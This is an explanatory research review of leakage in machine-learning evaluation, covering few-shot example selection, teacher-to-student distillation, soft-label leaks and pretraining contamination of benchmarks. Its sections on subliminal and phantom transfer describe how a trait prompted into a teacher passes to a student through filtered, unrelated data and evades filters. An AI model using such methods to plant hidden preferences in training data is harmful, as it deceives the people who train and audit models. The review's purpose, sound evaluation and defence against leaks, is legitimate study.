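In one dataset, every test request combined two domains, calendar events and the structure of an organisation. The pool consisted of requests from a single domain plus 0, 8, 16 or 32 mixed ones. Levy and colleagues gave the chosen examples to OpenAI's Codex and measured the percentage of programs that were exactly right:

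| How the examples were chosen | 0 mixed | 8 mixed | 16 mixed | 32 mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Most similar to the request | 17.0 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 50.3 |
| Covering the request's words | 35.3 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Covering predicted fragments (Cover-LS) | 0.3 | 53.3 | 58.3 | 73.5 |
| Covering the true answer's fragments | 40.7 | 77.3 | 73.5 | 75.3 |

With eight mixed examples in the pool, random selection scored 0.3% and Cover-LS scored 53.3%. Levy and colleagues openly count the mixed examples as training data, so their comparison is fair. But if a study claimed that its pool of 10,000 examples contained no mixed requests when it actually contained eight, a random draw of 24 would include one of them only about 2% of the time. A selector that searches for examples relevant to the test item would tend to find the mixed ones when they help most,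 so an error rate of less than 0.1% in the pool could affect a large share of the test.

The selector can leak information about the test answers even when the pool is clean. With no mixed examples in the pool, Cover-LS scored 0.3%, probably because the smaller model couldn't predict the right fragments. Cover-LS scored 40.7% when it used fragments of the true answer instead. The pool was the same, but the test answers now determined which examples went into the prompt. Levy and colleagues report this version only as an oracle, a reference point that relies on information unavailable in practice.

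Coverage isn't always a problem, though. Selecting examples to cover the words of the request scored 35.3% without mixed examples or access to the answers. This is good evidence that the model can combine two domains when the prompt includes relevant examples of each. It doesn't show that the model could do so with a fixed prompt, and the results from random selection suggest that it mostly couldn't.

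Coverage-based selection is still in use. *UCS* (2026) adds a coverage term to existing selectors so that they favour sets of examples that should represent more of the groups UCS finds in the pool. A few stray items from a held-out category could form such a group, so researchers would have to screen the pool before running the selector.

### When a clean prompt lowers the score

Removing every trace of the held-out category can produce the opposite error. *In-Context Fixation* found that when all eight examples carried the wrong label, accuracy collapsed to at most 12% in Qwen3-8B and the five smaller models tested, compared with 51–86% in the control with balanced labels. The weaker models' control scores were close to chance and varied a lot between runs, so the size of their drop is uncertain. But Pythia-1B, the Llama models and Qwen3-8B scored 90–100% on the experiment's tasks with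 no examples, so inability to do the tasks can't explain the collapse.

The four-label test is closer to an ordinary held-out study, because its examples still varied. With "dog" left out, accuracy on dogs was 1% for Pythia-1B, 44% for Llama-3.2-1B and 46% for Qwen3-8B. With all four labels in the examples, it was 78%, 78% and 92% respectively. With no examples, Pythia-1B scored 80% and Llama-3.2-1B 95%, so researchers who removed only dogs from the prompt might wrongly conclude that the models don't generalise to dogs.

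Measurements inside Llama-3.2-1B support the same conclusion. In the two-label test, the right answer could be read from the middle layers nearly every time, whichever examples the prompt contained. When all the examples carried the wrong label, the later layers replaced the right answer with a label from the examples, even though the model had already identified the category.

Gao and Gao's results suggest why a label missing from the examples is at a disadvantage. When labels were ordinary words, slightly more than half of a model's preference for the right label came from the examples, and the rest came from the word's meaning. A held-out label gets support only from its meaning, while labels that appear in the examples get support from both sources.

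The penalty varies between models and prompts. In *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025), removing the example labelled "Unknown" made models answer "Unknown" more often, and overall accuracy rose slightly. *In-Context Fixation* still found gaps of 52 to 87 percentage points in instruction-tuned models prompted with plain text. Switching to the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed the effect in a Qwen model.

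Larger models may be less vulnerable, judging by a related bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer in multiple-choice questions between options A and D and measured how much accuracy changed. Adding five examples increased the change from 15.3 to 56.9 points in Qwen3-1.7B, but reduced it from 3.6 to 2.2 in GPT-5.2 and from 8.1 to 7.2 in DeepSeek-V4. Size alone didn't prevent an increase, since the change rose from 1.6 to 10.1 in the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures concern option letters, so they don't show what happens in such models when a whole label is missing.

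### A prompt that avoids both errors

Using answers that don't depend on the category avoids this problem. Suppose the tested model has to sort questions into the twelve subjects of the invented study. An example labelled "medicine" would leak the category, but showing only the ten permitted labels could make the model less likely to give the other two. Replacing the labels with codes such as "foo" wouldn't help, because the model would need an example to link a code to medicine.

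The researchers can instead ask "Is this question about law?" and have the model answer yes or no. The prompt contains eight examples from permitted subjects, four with each answer. For each test question, they ask about each of the twelve subjects and choose the one with the highest probability of "yes". The word "medicine" then appears only in the final question, and both answers appear in the examples. The claim still has to allow for the subject's name appearing in the prompt, as it does with a list of options. The method takes twelve queries per test question instead of one.

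Stated confidence already has the same answer format in every subject, but the examples still have to show a range of values. If the researchers only delete the valerian question, the three remaining examples all state 80% or more, and the student may give high figures for medicine too. They should replace it with another gardening question with a stated confidence of 60%, perhaps about the year a rose variety first went on sale. Low confidence should also appear in other permitted subjects, so the student doesn't associate it with plants.

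The rest of the design follows from the experiments above:

1. Screen the example pool for withheld words, categories, combinations and sources, including lengths and depths beyond the permitted limit.
2. Use the same examples for every test item, so that no selector can search for a missing part.
3. Run each test item with several orders, ending equally often on each answer, and average the results. Picking the order with the best held-out score would be a selection leak.
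4. Keep the examples in the same place in every prompt. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, found across ten models that the start of the prompt gave the most stable and accurate results, with gains of up to six points.
5. Run the same test items with no examples. If the score is much higher without them, the examples are probably suppressing the right answer.

Letting the model reason before it answers may also help. In Li and colleagues' tests, examples with written reasoning cut the swing in Qwen3-1.7B from 56.9 points to 5.5. In GPT-5.2, however, they raised it from 2.2 to 8.1.

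If researchers can't change the answer format, for instance because they need to compare with a published benchmark, they can use a permitted subject to estimate the penalty for leaving a subject out of the examples. Suppose the student labels 90% of law questions correctly when the examples include law, and 55% when they don't. If it labels 50% of medicine questions correctly with no medicine in the examples, the fair comparison is with 55%, not 90%. Repeating this for all ten permitted subjects would show how much the penalty varies, and whether the five-point gap is meaningful.

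## How examples in a teacher's prompt reach the student

On the indirect route, the student never reads the teacher's examples, so information in them about a held-out category can change a test score only if it gets into the generated data, remains after filtering, and is learned by the student in training.

### One example in thousands of rows

Suppose the researchers in the invented study ask the teacher for 10,000 rows, one per request, and put the same four examples in every request. The valerian question could then travel like this:

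| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Teacher's prompt | The valerian question appears in all 10,000 requests |
| Generated answers | About 40 rows nearly repeat it. Another 300, on food poisoning, poisonous plants and medical negligence, follow its pattern: 60% confidence and advice to see a doctor |
| Filter | A near-duplicate check removes the 40. The 300 share little wording with the example, so they stay |
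| Training set | About 3% of the rows, labelled cookery, gardening or law, pair health with lower confidence |
| Student | It learns the pattern from those rows |
| Test | It states 60% on medicine questions and appears well calibrated |

These counts are made up, but real pipelines repeat examples on this scale. Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *CRAFT Your Dataset*, built training sets of up to 25,000 rows from as few as eight worked examples. Each request to the teacher contained three examples drawn at random and a web document to turn into a new item. With a pool of 32 examples, each would appear in 25,000 × 3/32 ≈ 2,300 requests. With a pool of eight, each would appear in about 9,400. The GPT-4o teacher in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) also gets five examples from the original dataset with each request for a school maths question.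 *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* describes a single handwritten example that goes into every request.

CRAFT's examples also work as search queries. CRAFT retrieves half of its web documents by their similarity to individual examples and the other half by their similarity to the average of all the examples. If the 32 examples shared the first half equally, each would bring in about 390 documents. A question about valerian tea would tend to retrieve pages about herbal remedies, so medicine could enter the training set through the documents even if the example itself had no effect on the teacher.

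The instructions around the examples often strengthen their effect. A prompt for cybersecurity data in *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) requires new items to be the "SAME TYPES OF TASKS as the examples". It also limits the teacher to writing questions without answers. In the invented study, this restriction would stop the teacher from writing "60%" into any answer, but questions about doses could still reach the student.

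Some pipelines generate new variations of particular examples. In *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) trained a student on a small seed dataset, found the seed items it still got wrong, and asked GPT-3.5 for one new item like each of them. They added the new items to the training data and repeated the process ten times. The student could easily keep getting a stray medicine question in the seed data wrong, because nothing else in the data covers medicine, and every round would then add a new variation of that question.

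Lee and colleagues limited this growth by showing the teacher only the original seed items, so one persistent error could become at most 11 rows. If they had also shown the teacher new items, an item whose variations the student always got wrong could have doubled each round, reaching 1,024 rows. When they tried this on a school maths dataset, the pipeline added 4,302 rows instead of 471, and accuracy was 18% instead of 24%.

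The filters in both pipelines mainly remove repetition. CRAFT drops rows that closely match an example or another row. LLM2LLM uses a looser threshold that removes little more than exact matches, because Lee and colleagues wanted the new items to stay close to the task. Neither filter would remove a new question about herbal doses.

### What generated text keeps from its examples

An older experiment shows that examples can strongly bias a teacher towards their own categories. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (Xu, Ren and Jia, 2022) introduced CoNAL, a method that trains a classifier to be less confident on classes missing from its training data. Its teacher, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, received one labelled example from each known class and a new label to write about. For news articles, 82% of the new labels named a new class. But when the researchers read 400 of the articles,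 only 41% belonged to a new class, and about half belonged to the classes in the examples. Today's teachers presumably follow the label more closely, though their prompts also rely on examples.

LLM2LLM checked for overlap in wording rather than category. Lee and colleagues worried that GPT-3.5 had seen the test data in its own training and might reproduce it. They removed common words and punctuation, then measured the proportion of words each generated item shared with training and test items.

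| Dataset | Average overlap with training items | Average overlap with test items | Generated items with over 66% overlap with the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 52% | 26% | 0% |
| CaseHOLD (court rulings) | 31% | 26% | 0% |
| SNIPS (voice commands) | 60% | 46% | 7.9% |
| TREC (types of question) | 48% | 33% | 6.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 34% | 25% | 0% |

For SST-2, the test column refers to the development set because the test labels aren't public. Lee and colleagues attribute the high overlaps in SNIPS and TREC to very short texts. The 7.9% figure for generated voice commands is only three of 38 items.

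The gap between the two averages is a rough measure of how much wording the teacher took from its seed items. It was 26 points for school maths but only 5 for court rulings, even though the teacher was writing new items from old ones there too. Low overlap therefore doesn't mean a seed item had little influence.

Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar check on CRAFT using runs of five words. Their generated datasets were less than 0.4% similar to the test sets. The human-written training set for the biology test was 16.6% similar to it, so by this measure generated data can be less similar to a test set than the benchmark's own training data is.

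They also compared three sources for the initial examples: people, the benchmark's own training set, and a language model working without examples. If the benchmark's examples gave the student special help with the benchmark's test, the version that used them should have scored clearly higher. On medicine and common-sense questions, the three versions differed by about one percentage point at most. On summarisation, the gap reached nine points in favour of the examples people wrote, but it narrowed as the datasets grew. These results are weak evidence against source leaks, but they aren't evidence about category leaks, because every version of the medicine experiment used medicine examples.

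CRAFT may be unusually robust here because its teacher also has a document to work from. Ziegler and colleagues repeated the comparison with Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct, which give the teacher only the examples. Across five tasks, scores varied with the choice of source by an average standard deviation of 4.3 points for Self-Instruct and 3.5 for Evol-Instruct, against 1.6 for CRAFT. The teacher in the invented study has no documents either, so its four examples probably matter more than they would in CRAFT.

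### Telling the teacher what to avoid

The instruction "do not write about medicine or astronomy" puts the held-out names into the teacher's prompt. It might also make the teacher more likely to write about those subjects, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

The evidence for such a rebound is mixed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measures how easily a concept can be recovered from a model's internal activity. The concept was somewhat harder to recover when the prompt told the model to suppress it than when the prompt simply mentioned it, so the instruction didn't consistently backfire. But recovery was far harder when the prompt didn't mention the concept at all.

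*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases in which a model used a word it had been told not to use. In 40% of these failures, the ban had made the word less likely, but not by enough. In 33% it had made little difference, and in 27% it had made the word more likely. When the model had little reason to use the word anyway, as with a teacher writing about gardening, failures were rare, but those that did occur were typically of this last kind. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also studies this rebound, but it measures the probabilities of single English words, not generated text, so it can't show how often a teacher would go on to write a medicine question.

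*Semantic Gravity Wells* suggests naming a broader category instead of the forbidden word, as in "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris". This doesn't help when researchers want to withhold the category itself.

A teacher can also obey a ban on words and still write about the subject, as players do in the party game Taboo when they describe a target without using the words on a list. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), language models play Taboo under three restrictions: banning the words in the prompt, blocking the forbidden tokens as the model writes, and suppressing the corresponding concepts inside the model. Blocking tokens would keep "medicine" out of the invented study's training data, but it wouldn't keep out the valerian question.

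For CoNAL, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3 to extend the list of known classes, deleted the name of the withheld class from the result instead of banning the class in the prompt, and had GPT-J write examples for the remaining names. Closely related names stayed on the list. When "sadness" was the withheld emotion, "despair" remained, and GPT-J wrote a message about not feeling good enough. When science and technology news was withheld, "technology" remained. This suited their aim of preparing a classifier for classes it might encounter later, but it would make it false to claim that the teacher had written nothing about the withheld class.

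Their results also give a rough idea of how little the deletion withheld. The score below, out of 100 and averaged over four datasets, is higher when a classifier is right on known classes and less confident on unfamiliar ones.

| Extra training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 89.3 |
| Generated texts, with no new labels in the prompt | 91.8 |
| Generated texts for new labels, withheld name deleted (CoNAL) | 92.3 |
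| Generated texts for the withheld name | 92.7 |
| Real texts from the withheld class | 94.8 |

Using the withheld name added only 0.4 points, perhaps because neighbouring labels had already provided most of the same information. But generated texts with no new labels did nearly as well, so much of the benefit may have come from unfamiliar text in general.

Filtering the output instead lets researchers inspect the removed rows, but the filter has to judge meaning. Xu and colleagues used a thesaurus to remove new labels that were synonyms of known ones, which eliminated 21% of the labels for emotions but only 2% of those for news. Subjects such as medicine resemble news topics in that they overlap without being synonyms.

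In the invented study, a separate model could take the names of the held-out categories and drop any row that could serve as a medicine or astronomy question, much as Marks and colleagues screened their demonstrations. None of these studies compares a ban with a filter on the same teacher, so we don't know how many more leaks the filter would prevent.

### Training without any text from the teacher

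Some methods leave a filter nothing to read. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student, and only the teacher's prompt contains private material, such as a worked solution or a demonstration. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe these steps:

1. The student answers a training question without the private material.
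2. A frozen copy of the model, acting as teacher, receives the question and the private material. At each position in the student's answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes no answer of its own.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For a question $x$, private material $r$ and a student's answer $y$, the training objective is to minimise

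$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer before position $t$. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when $p_T$ and $p_S$ match, and grows when $p_S$ is low for tokens with high $p_T$. Only the teacher's term includes the private material $r$.

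To see how a leak could pass through this formula, suppose the teacher's prompt contains the valerian example and the student has written an answer about food poisoning, ending in "Confidence:". The student gives "80%" a probability of 0.7 and "60%" a probability of 0.1, while the teacher gives each 0.4. Training lowers the student's probability for "80%" and raises it for "60%", each in proportion to the difference of 0.3. If the student went on to write "80%" in that answer, as it may well have, the lower figure would not appear in the stored text.

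It is hard to tell how much of the private material students absorb, because they can improve without it. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and averaged its scores on four maths benchmarks:

| Teacher's prompt and mode | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 |
| Solution to the same problem | 59.5 |
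| Solution to a different problem | 67.6 |
| Solution to the same problem, thinking mode | 59.4 |
| No solution, thinking mode | 60.3 |

The student always had thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, switched off. Giving the teacher the correct solution worked no better than giving it none, and worse than giving it a solution to a different problem. Shrestha and Tessier found that the students' predictions moved more towards those the model makes in thinking mode than in the direction the solutions suggested. A large gain is therefore poor evidence that the student has absorbed the private material in the teacher's prompt.

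In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) measured how much the solutions contributed by training otherwise identical students without them. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points without a solution and 3.1 with a polished one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant once they allowed for testing six kinds of private material. In SmolLM3-3B, a complete reasoning trace added 2.0 points halfway through training. By the end, both students scored below the untrained model, although the one trained with the trace had fallen less.

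The effect also depended on how the students answered during training. Training with the same problems and solutions improved both models when they gave short, direct answers, but made them worse when Zhang and colleagues had them write long reasoning. The longer answers also changed how much of each response the training covered, so length and style of reasoning could both have contributed.

Robert and Qader conclude that private material helps only if the student could work it out for itself at test time. Otherwise the student may learn shortcuts that later fail. They also say that a teacher with the answer in its prompt is less likely to produce words such as "wait" or "maybe", and that training can then make the student express less uncertainty too. In the invented study, this could raise the student's stated confidence on every subject, including the held-out ones.

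Private material can also appear openly in a student's answers. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measures how often this happened on TauBench, a test for models that use tools, and finds no increase during training. *Leaky Students* (2026) treats the problem as one of privacy and examines whether an outsider can tell that a particular question and reference answer were used in training.

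In the maths experiments, the private solution changed with every problem. Few-shot examples usually stay the same, so they push the student in a similar direction each time, which may make their influence easier to absorb. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) connects self-distillation with context distillation, which deliberately trains the effect of a prompt into a model. The valerian example could affect the student in the same way, but these studies didn't test a withheld category, so the size of the risk is unknown.

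### Facts hidden in soft labels

A hard label names one answer, while a soft label gives the teacher's probability for every possible answer. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) showed that soft labels can pass on information about items the student never saw. They gave random labels from three classes to points on a plane, so there was no rule to learn, and trained a teacher until it had memorised every point. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students with hard labels scored about 30%, roughly chance, while students with the teacher's soft labels scored about 50%.

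Soft labels can pass on a teacher's memorised answers because the teacher's probabilities for one point depend on all the data it was fitted to, including the other points. With enough soft labels, a student can reconstruct the teacher's whole function, including the memorised answers.

How much gets through depends on the temperature $\tau$, which controls how evenly a model's raw scores $z$ turn into probabilities:

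$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities, so the labels keep more information about the less likely answers. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to one answer, so a soft label is nearly the same as a hard label.

Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with small transformers on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113). They stopped training the teacher when it had memorised 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums but had not yet learned the general rule. At a temperature of 10, students trained on enough of the memorised sums also got the rest of those right, but still failed on most sums outside the teacher's training set. At a temperature of 0.1, the students' results no longer depended on which teacher had made the labels.

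The effect therefore needed a teacher that had memorised the withheld items, a high enough temperature and enough soft labels. Most few-shot teachers pass on only text, so they can't leak items this way. On-policy self-distillation uses the teacher's full probabilities, so it could leak test items if the teacher was trained on them. The experiments don't show that a student could recover an item that appeared only in the teacher's prompt.

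### Traits carried by unrelated text

Ordinary text can also carry information that a reader wouldn't find. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on 25,800 of the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher, and its own prompt didn't mention cats.

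The result depended on the training method. When training could change all of the student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training could change only a small set of added weights, known as a low-rank adapter, the student did so 87% of the time with the smallest adapter. Larger adapters transferred the preference less. Penalties that kept the weight changes small strengthened the transfer, as did adding distinct training examples, but repeating the same examples didn't.

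Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer for each kind of training, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. But a simple question about favourites can also miss a trait. Many students answered it with "Qwen", the name of the model, yet mentioned their animal when asked for a story.

Transfer through numbers is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. A related effect, phantom transfer, can occur between different models. The teacher is prompted to have a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, and then answers everyday requests. Rules and a language model remove answers that refer to the country or hint at the preference, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it. Later work found that people and language models can often spot traces of the preference in the filtered answers, which may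 explain how it passes between different models. If so, a better filter could stop some of this transfer, though not transfer through numbers.

These experiments are relevant to few-shot teachers because the trait came only from the teacher's prompt. Ordinary pipelines can meet the other conditions too. CRAFT's teacher and main student were both versions of Mistral 7B, and training on up to 25,000 rows changed only an adapter. LLM2LLM was much less exposed because its teacher was GPT-3.5, its student was Llama 2, and training changed all of the student's weights. Neither study looked for hidden traits.

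It is uncertain whether the valerian example could affect a student through, say, history questions alone. Feng and colleagues' main experiments used a direct statement of a simple preference. "Be less confident when a question involves doses" is a more complicated habit, and the teacher would have to infer it from one example. Choosing a teacher from a different model family would reduce the risk, but the example could still affect the student through questions about food poisoning, which is the more obvious route.

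A prompt can pass on a trait even when the teacher writes none of the training data. In logit-linear selection, researchers start with an existing dataset of paired better and worse answers. They measure how much a biased prompt increases the teacher's preference for the better answer in each pair, keep the pairs with the largest increases, and train the student on those. The student can pick up the bias from this selection. If the researchers in the invented study used a teacher to choose among existing rows, they would need to keep the valerian example out of the teacher's prompt there as well.

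## What a clean prompt cannot rule out: exposure in pretraining

Suppose the researchers in the invented study replace the valerian question and find nothing else about medicine or astronomy in their prompts or training data. The teacher and the student were still pretrained largely on web text, which includes a great many medical questions, answers and warnings to check a dose with a doctor. The student might therefore state lower confidence about doses even though no example in the study suggested it.

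The researchers can still truthfully say that they left medicine out of their own prompts and data. But however carefully they check the prompts, they can't claim that the student is estimating its certainty on a subject that was absent from all its training.

### The same problem in image and video recognition

Image-recognition researchers ran into this problem before few-shot prompting became common. In zero-shot image recognition, a system has no labelled training pictures of some classes and has to name them from descriptions, such as lists of attributes like "striped". In a typical system, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, turns each picture into a list of numbers. A second component learns to match those numbers to the descriptions, using only the training classes.

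Researchers kept the test classes out of the data used to train the classifier but often overlooked the data used to pretrain the image model. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared the test classes of several benchmarks with the 1,000 ImageNet classes used for pretraining. In the aPY benchmark, 7 of the 12 test classes were also pretraining classes, including zebra, wolf and mug. In AWA1, a benchmark of animals, 6 of the 10 were, including leopard and giant panda. Every method they tested was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the other test classes.

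They then proposed new splits without overlap. On AWA1, all 13 methods lost between 8.7 and 27.6 points of accuracy. The method that had led with 80.6% fell to 53.0% and ninth place. On aPY, however, nine methods improved and three got worse. The new splits test different classes, some of which may be easier or harder, so the change in score doesn't isolate the effect of exposure.

Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021), in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, found the same flaw in video recognition and dealt with this difficulty. They point out that a zero-shot test has to meet two conditions:

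$$Y_{\text{train}} \cap Y_{\text{test}} = \varnothing, \qquad Y_{\text{pretrain}} \cap Y_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$$

The usual splits kept test classes out of the training set but not out of the pretraining data. The standard pretraining dataset covered 70 of the 101 classes in one benchmark, 29 of 51 in another and 13 of 16 in a third, which the researchers dropped. Comparing class names didn't reveal every overlap. By running the pretrained network on the videos, they also found that "typing" in one dataset matched "using computer" in the other.

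Gowda and colleagues compared their clean split with random splits of the same size. All six methods scored lower on the clean split, by 1.1 to 8.9 points. When the systems received a few labelled examples of each test class, the gap reached 17.1 points. The researchers then repeated the zero-shot comparison with hand-designed video features that involve no pretraining, and the gap almost disappeared. The clean test classes were therefore not much harder in themselves, and exposure in pretraining probably caused most of the difference.

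### Replacing real words with invented ones

In 2022, researchers tested whether pretrained language models had the same kind of unfair advantage on COGS, a dataset that tests combinations withheld from training. Models must turn English sentences into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. A word such as "hedgehog" appears in a single training sentence, as part of the subject, and the test uses it as an object. A model trained only on COGS has to work out the new use from other nouns. But T5, which was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text, had almost certainly read sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. The base version of T5 scored 83% on the test, matching the result in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*.

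The researchers replaced the controlled words in two ways. In one version, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after searching T5's pretraining text to confirm that the strings didn't occur there. T5's tokenizer splits such a string into familiar pieces. In the other, they added new tokens to T5's vocabulary, each with a new embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token in the model.

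Accuracy fell to 64–69% with invented strings and to 32% at best with new embeddings. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated T5's ability to generalise, by 14 to 19 percentage points based on the invented strings and by about 51 based on the new embeddings.

Their own control casts doubt on the first figure. They also tested T5 on new sentences in which the replaced word kept the position it had in training, so that no generalisation to a new position was necessary:

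| Controlled words | Familiar position | New position | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 79% | 37% | 32% |
| New embeddings, starting near the average of existing ones | 38% | 7% | 6% |

The full test is harder because it also includes new sentence structures.

Replacing the real words with invented strings lowered T5's accuracy by roughly 20 points in both new and familiar positions. With the invented strings, T5 did at least as well in new positions as in familiar ones, so most of the drop seems to come from difficulty handling an unfamiliar word, not from a failure to combine known parts. The size of the drop therefore doesn't measure how much remembered sentences about hedgehogs had raised the original score.

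When new embeddings started with random values, accuracy was 42 points lower in new positions than in familiar ones, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the result. But pretraining seems to have caused much of the problem. With new embeddings, a smaller T5 with no pretraining scored 75%, while the fully pretrained version scored 28%. A version pretrained on 100 million tokens scored 79%, so accuracy didn't fall steadily with more pretraining. Pretraining may have hurt accuracy because the new embeddings were unlike those the network had learned to process.

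*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Its invented embeddings were as close to the centre of the real embeddings as those of real words are, but did not closely resemble any particular word's. The models had to choose "a" or "an" before an invented word. They nearly always chose "a" when its embedding was near those of words beginning with a consonant, and mostly chose "an" when it was near those of words beginning with a vowel. The task is much simpler than COGS, but the result suggests that pretrained models can use a new embedding if its values are suitable.

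In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Cases and colleagues call a test fair if the model has received enough data to support the generalisation it needs to make. COGS with new embeddings seems fair by this standard, because an unpretrained network learned most of it from the same training sentences. The pretrained T5 still failed, perhaps because of how the new tokens were added. So a model can fail even a fair test for a reason that has little to do with the ability under study.

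### Test items in current training data

Training datasets have grown enormously since T5, which makes it more likely that they contain test items. The developers of Olmo 3 published its training data, so outsiders can look. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data. For two programming benchmarks, they did the following:

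1. Convert every training text and test problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Find the 100 training texts closest to each problem.
3. Ask a language model whether any of them is a semantic duplicate, which has the same content in different words.

Researchers found at least one duplicate for 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. About half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. Developers usually screen training data for runs of words shared with benchmarks, which doesn't catch semantic duplicates. Many of these duplicates are probably accidental, since different people write similar exercises.

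To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 rows of ordinary data. They then repeated the training with 500 of those rows replaced by rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark they hadn't found in Olmo 3's data.

| Training | Test mysteries | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| Clean rows only | All | 50.0% | 53.6% |
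| With 500 duplicates | The half with duplicates | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| With 500 duplicates | The other half | 54.4% | 52.0% |

The duplicates clearly helped on the mysteries they copied. The evidence that they helped on the others is weak, because Olmo 3 gained about four points over clean training and Qwen3 lost about two. Spiesberger and colleagues may also have used too many duplicates. They based the number on how often MBPP exercises recur in training data, and simple exercises are probably much more common than these long mysteries.

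Training Olmo 3 only on duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries raised its accuracy on the other half by about 20 points, but barely changed its score on a different detective benchmark. The model had apparently learned something specific to MuSR rather than how to solve mysteries in general. In the invented study, a student model that had seen part of a medical exam in pretraining might likewise do well on questions from that exam that it had never seen.

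Some models can recite questions from the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the researchers gave four base models ordinary few-shot prompts and let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to produce other questions from the same test, with their correct answers, although none were in the prompt. In total, it reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, compared with 9% and 0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

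The researchers recalculated each model's scores with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it can also recite.

The test for recitation is also strict in that it counts an item only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all match. ERNIE's rate was only 6% on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a model hasn't seen the test, and a researcher can't assume that a base model is a clean starting point for training a student.

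### New questions on a familiar subject

The researchers in the invented study could avoid memorised items by writing new medicine questions after both models had finished pretraining, but the student's pretraining data would still have included medicine.

In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) separated these two kinds of exposure in forecasting. They tested 13 forecasting methods, including six pretrained models, on data recorded after the last model's release, so no model could have memorised the answers. The largest gain for a pretrained model was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best one's error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method. That model belongs to the TimesFM family, whose developers say Wikipedia page visits make up the bulk of its pretraining data.

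Wikipedia data might suit pretrained models in general. To check, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with Chronos, another pretrained family, on identical data. When they ranked all the methods on each series, TimesFM averaged 0.53 places ahead of Chronos on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere. Other differences between the two families could have contributed to this gap, but TimesFM's familiarity with the domain is a plausible reason.

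It is just as hard to ensure that withheld combinations are new to the model. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, studied CLIP models, which match pictures to captions. Compositional benchmarks test whether a model attaches each attribute to the right object, for instance by distinguishing "a red car and a blue door" from "a blue car and a red door". Peng and colleagues used COCO, a popular set of captioned pictures, as a stand-in for the training data. In one benchmark, only 1.2% of the samples shared no attribute–object pair with COCO.

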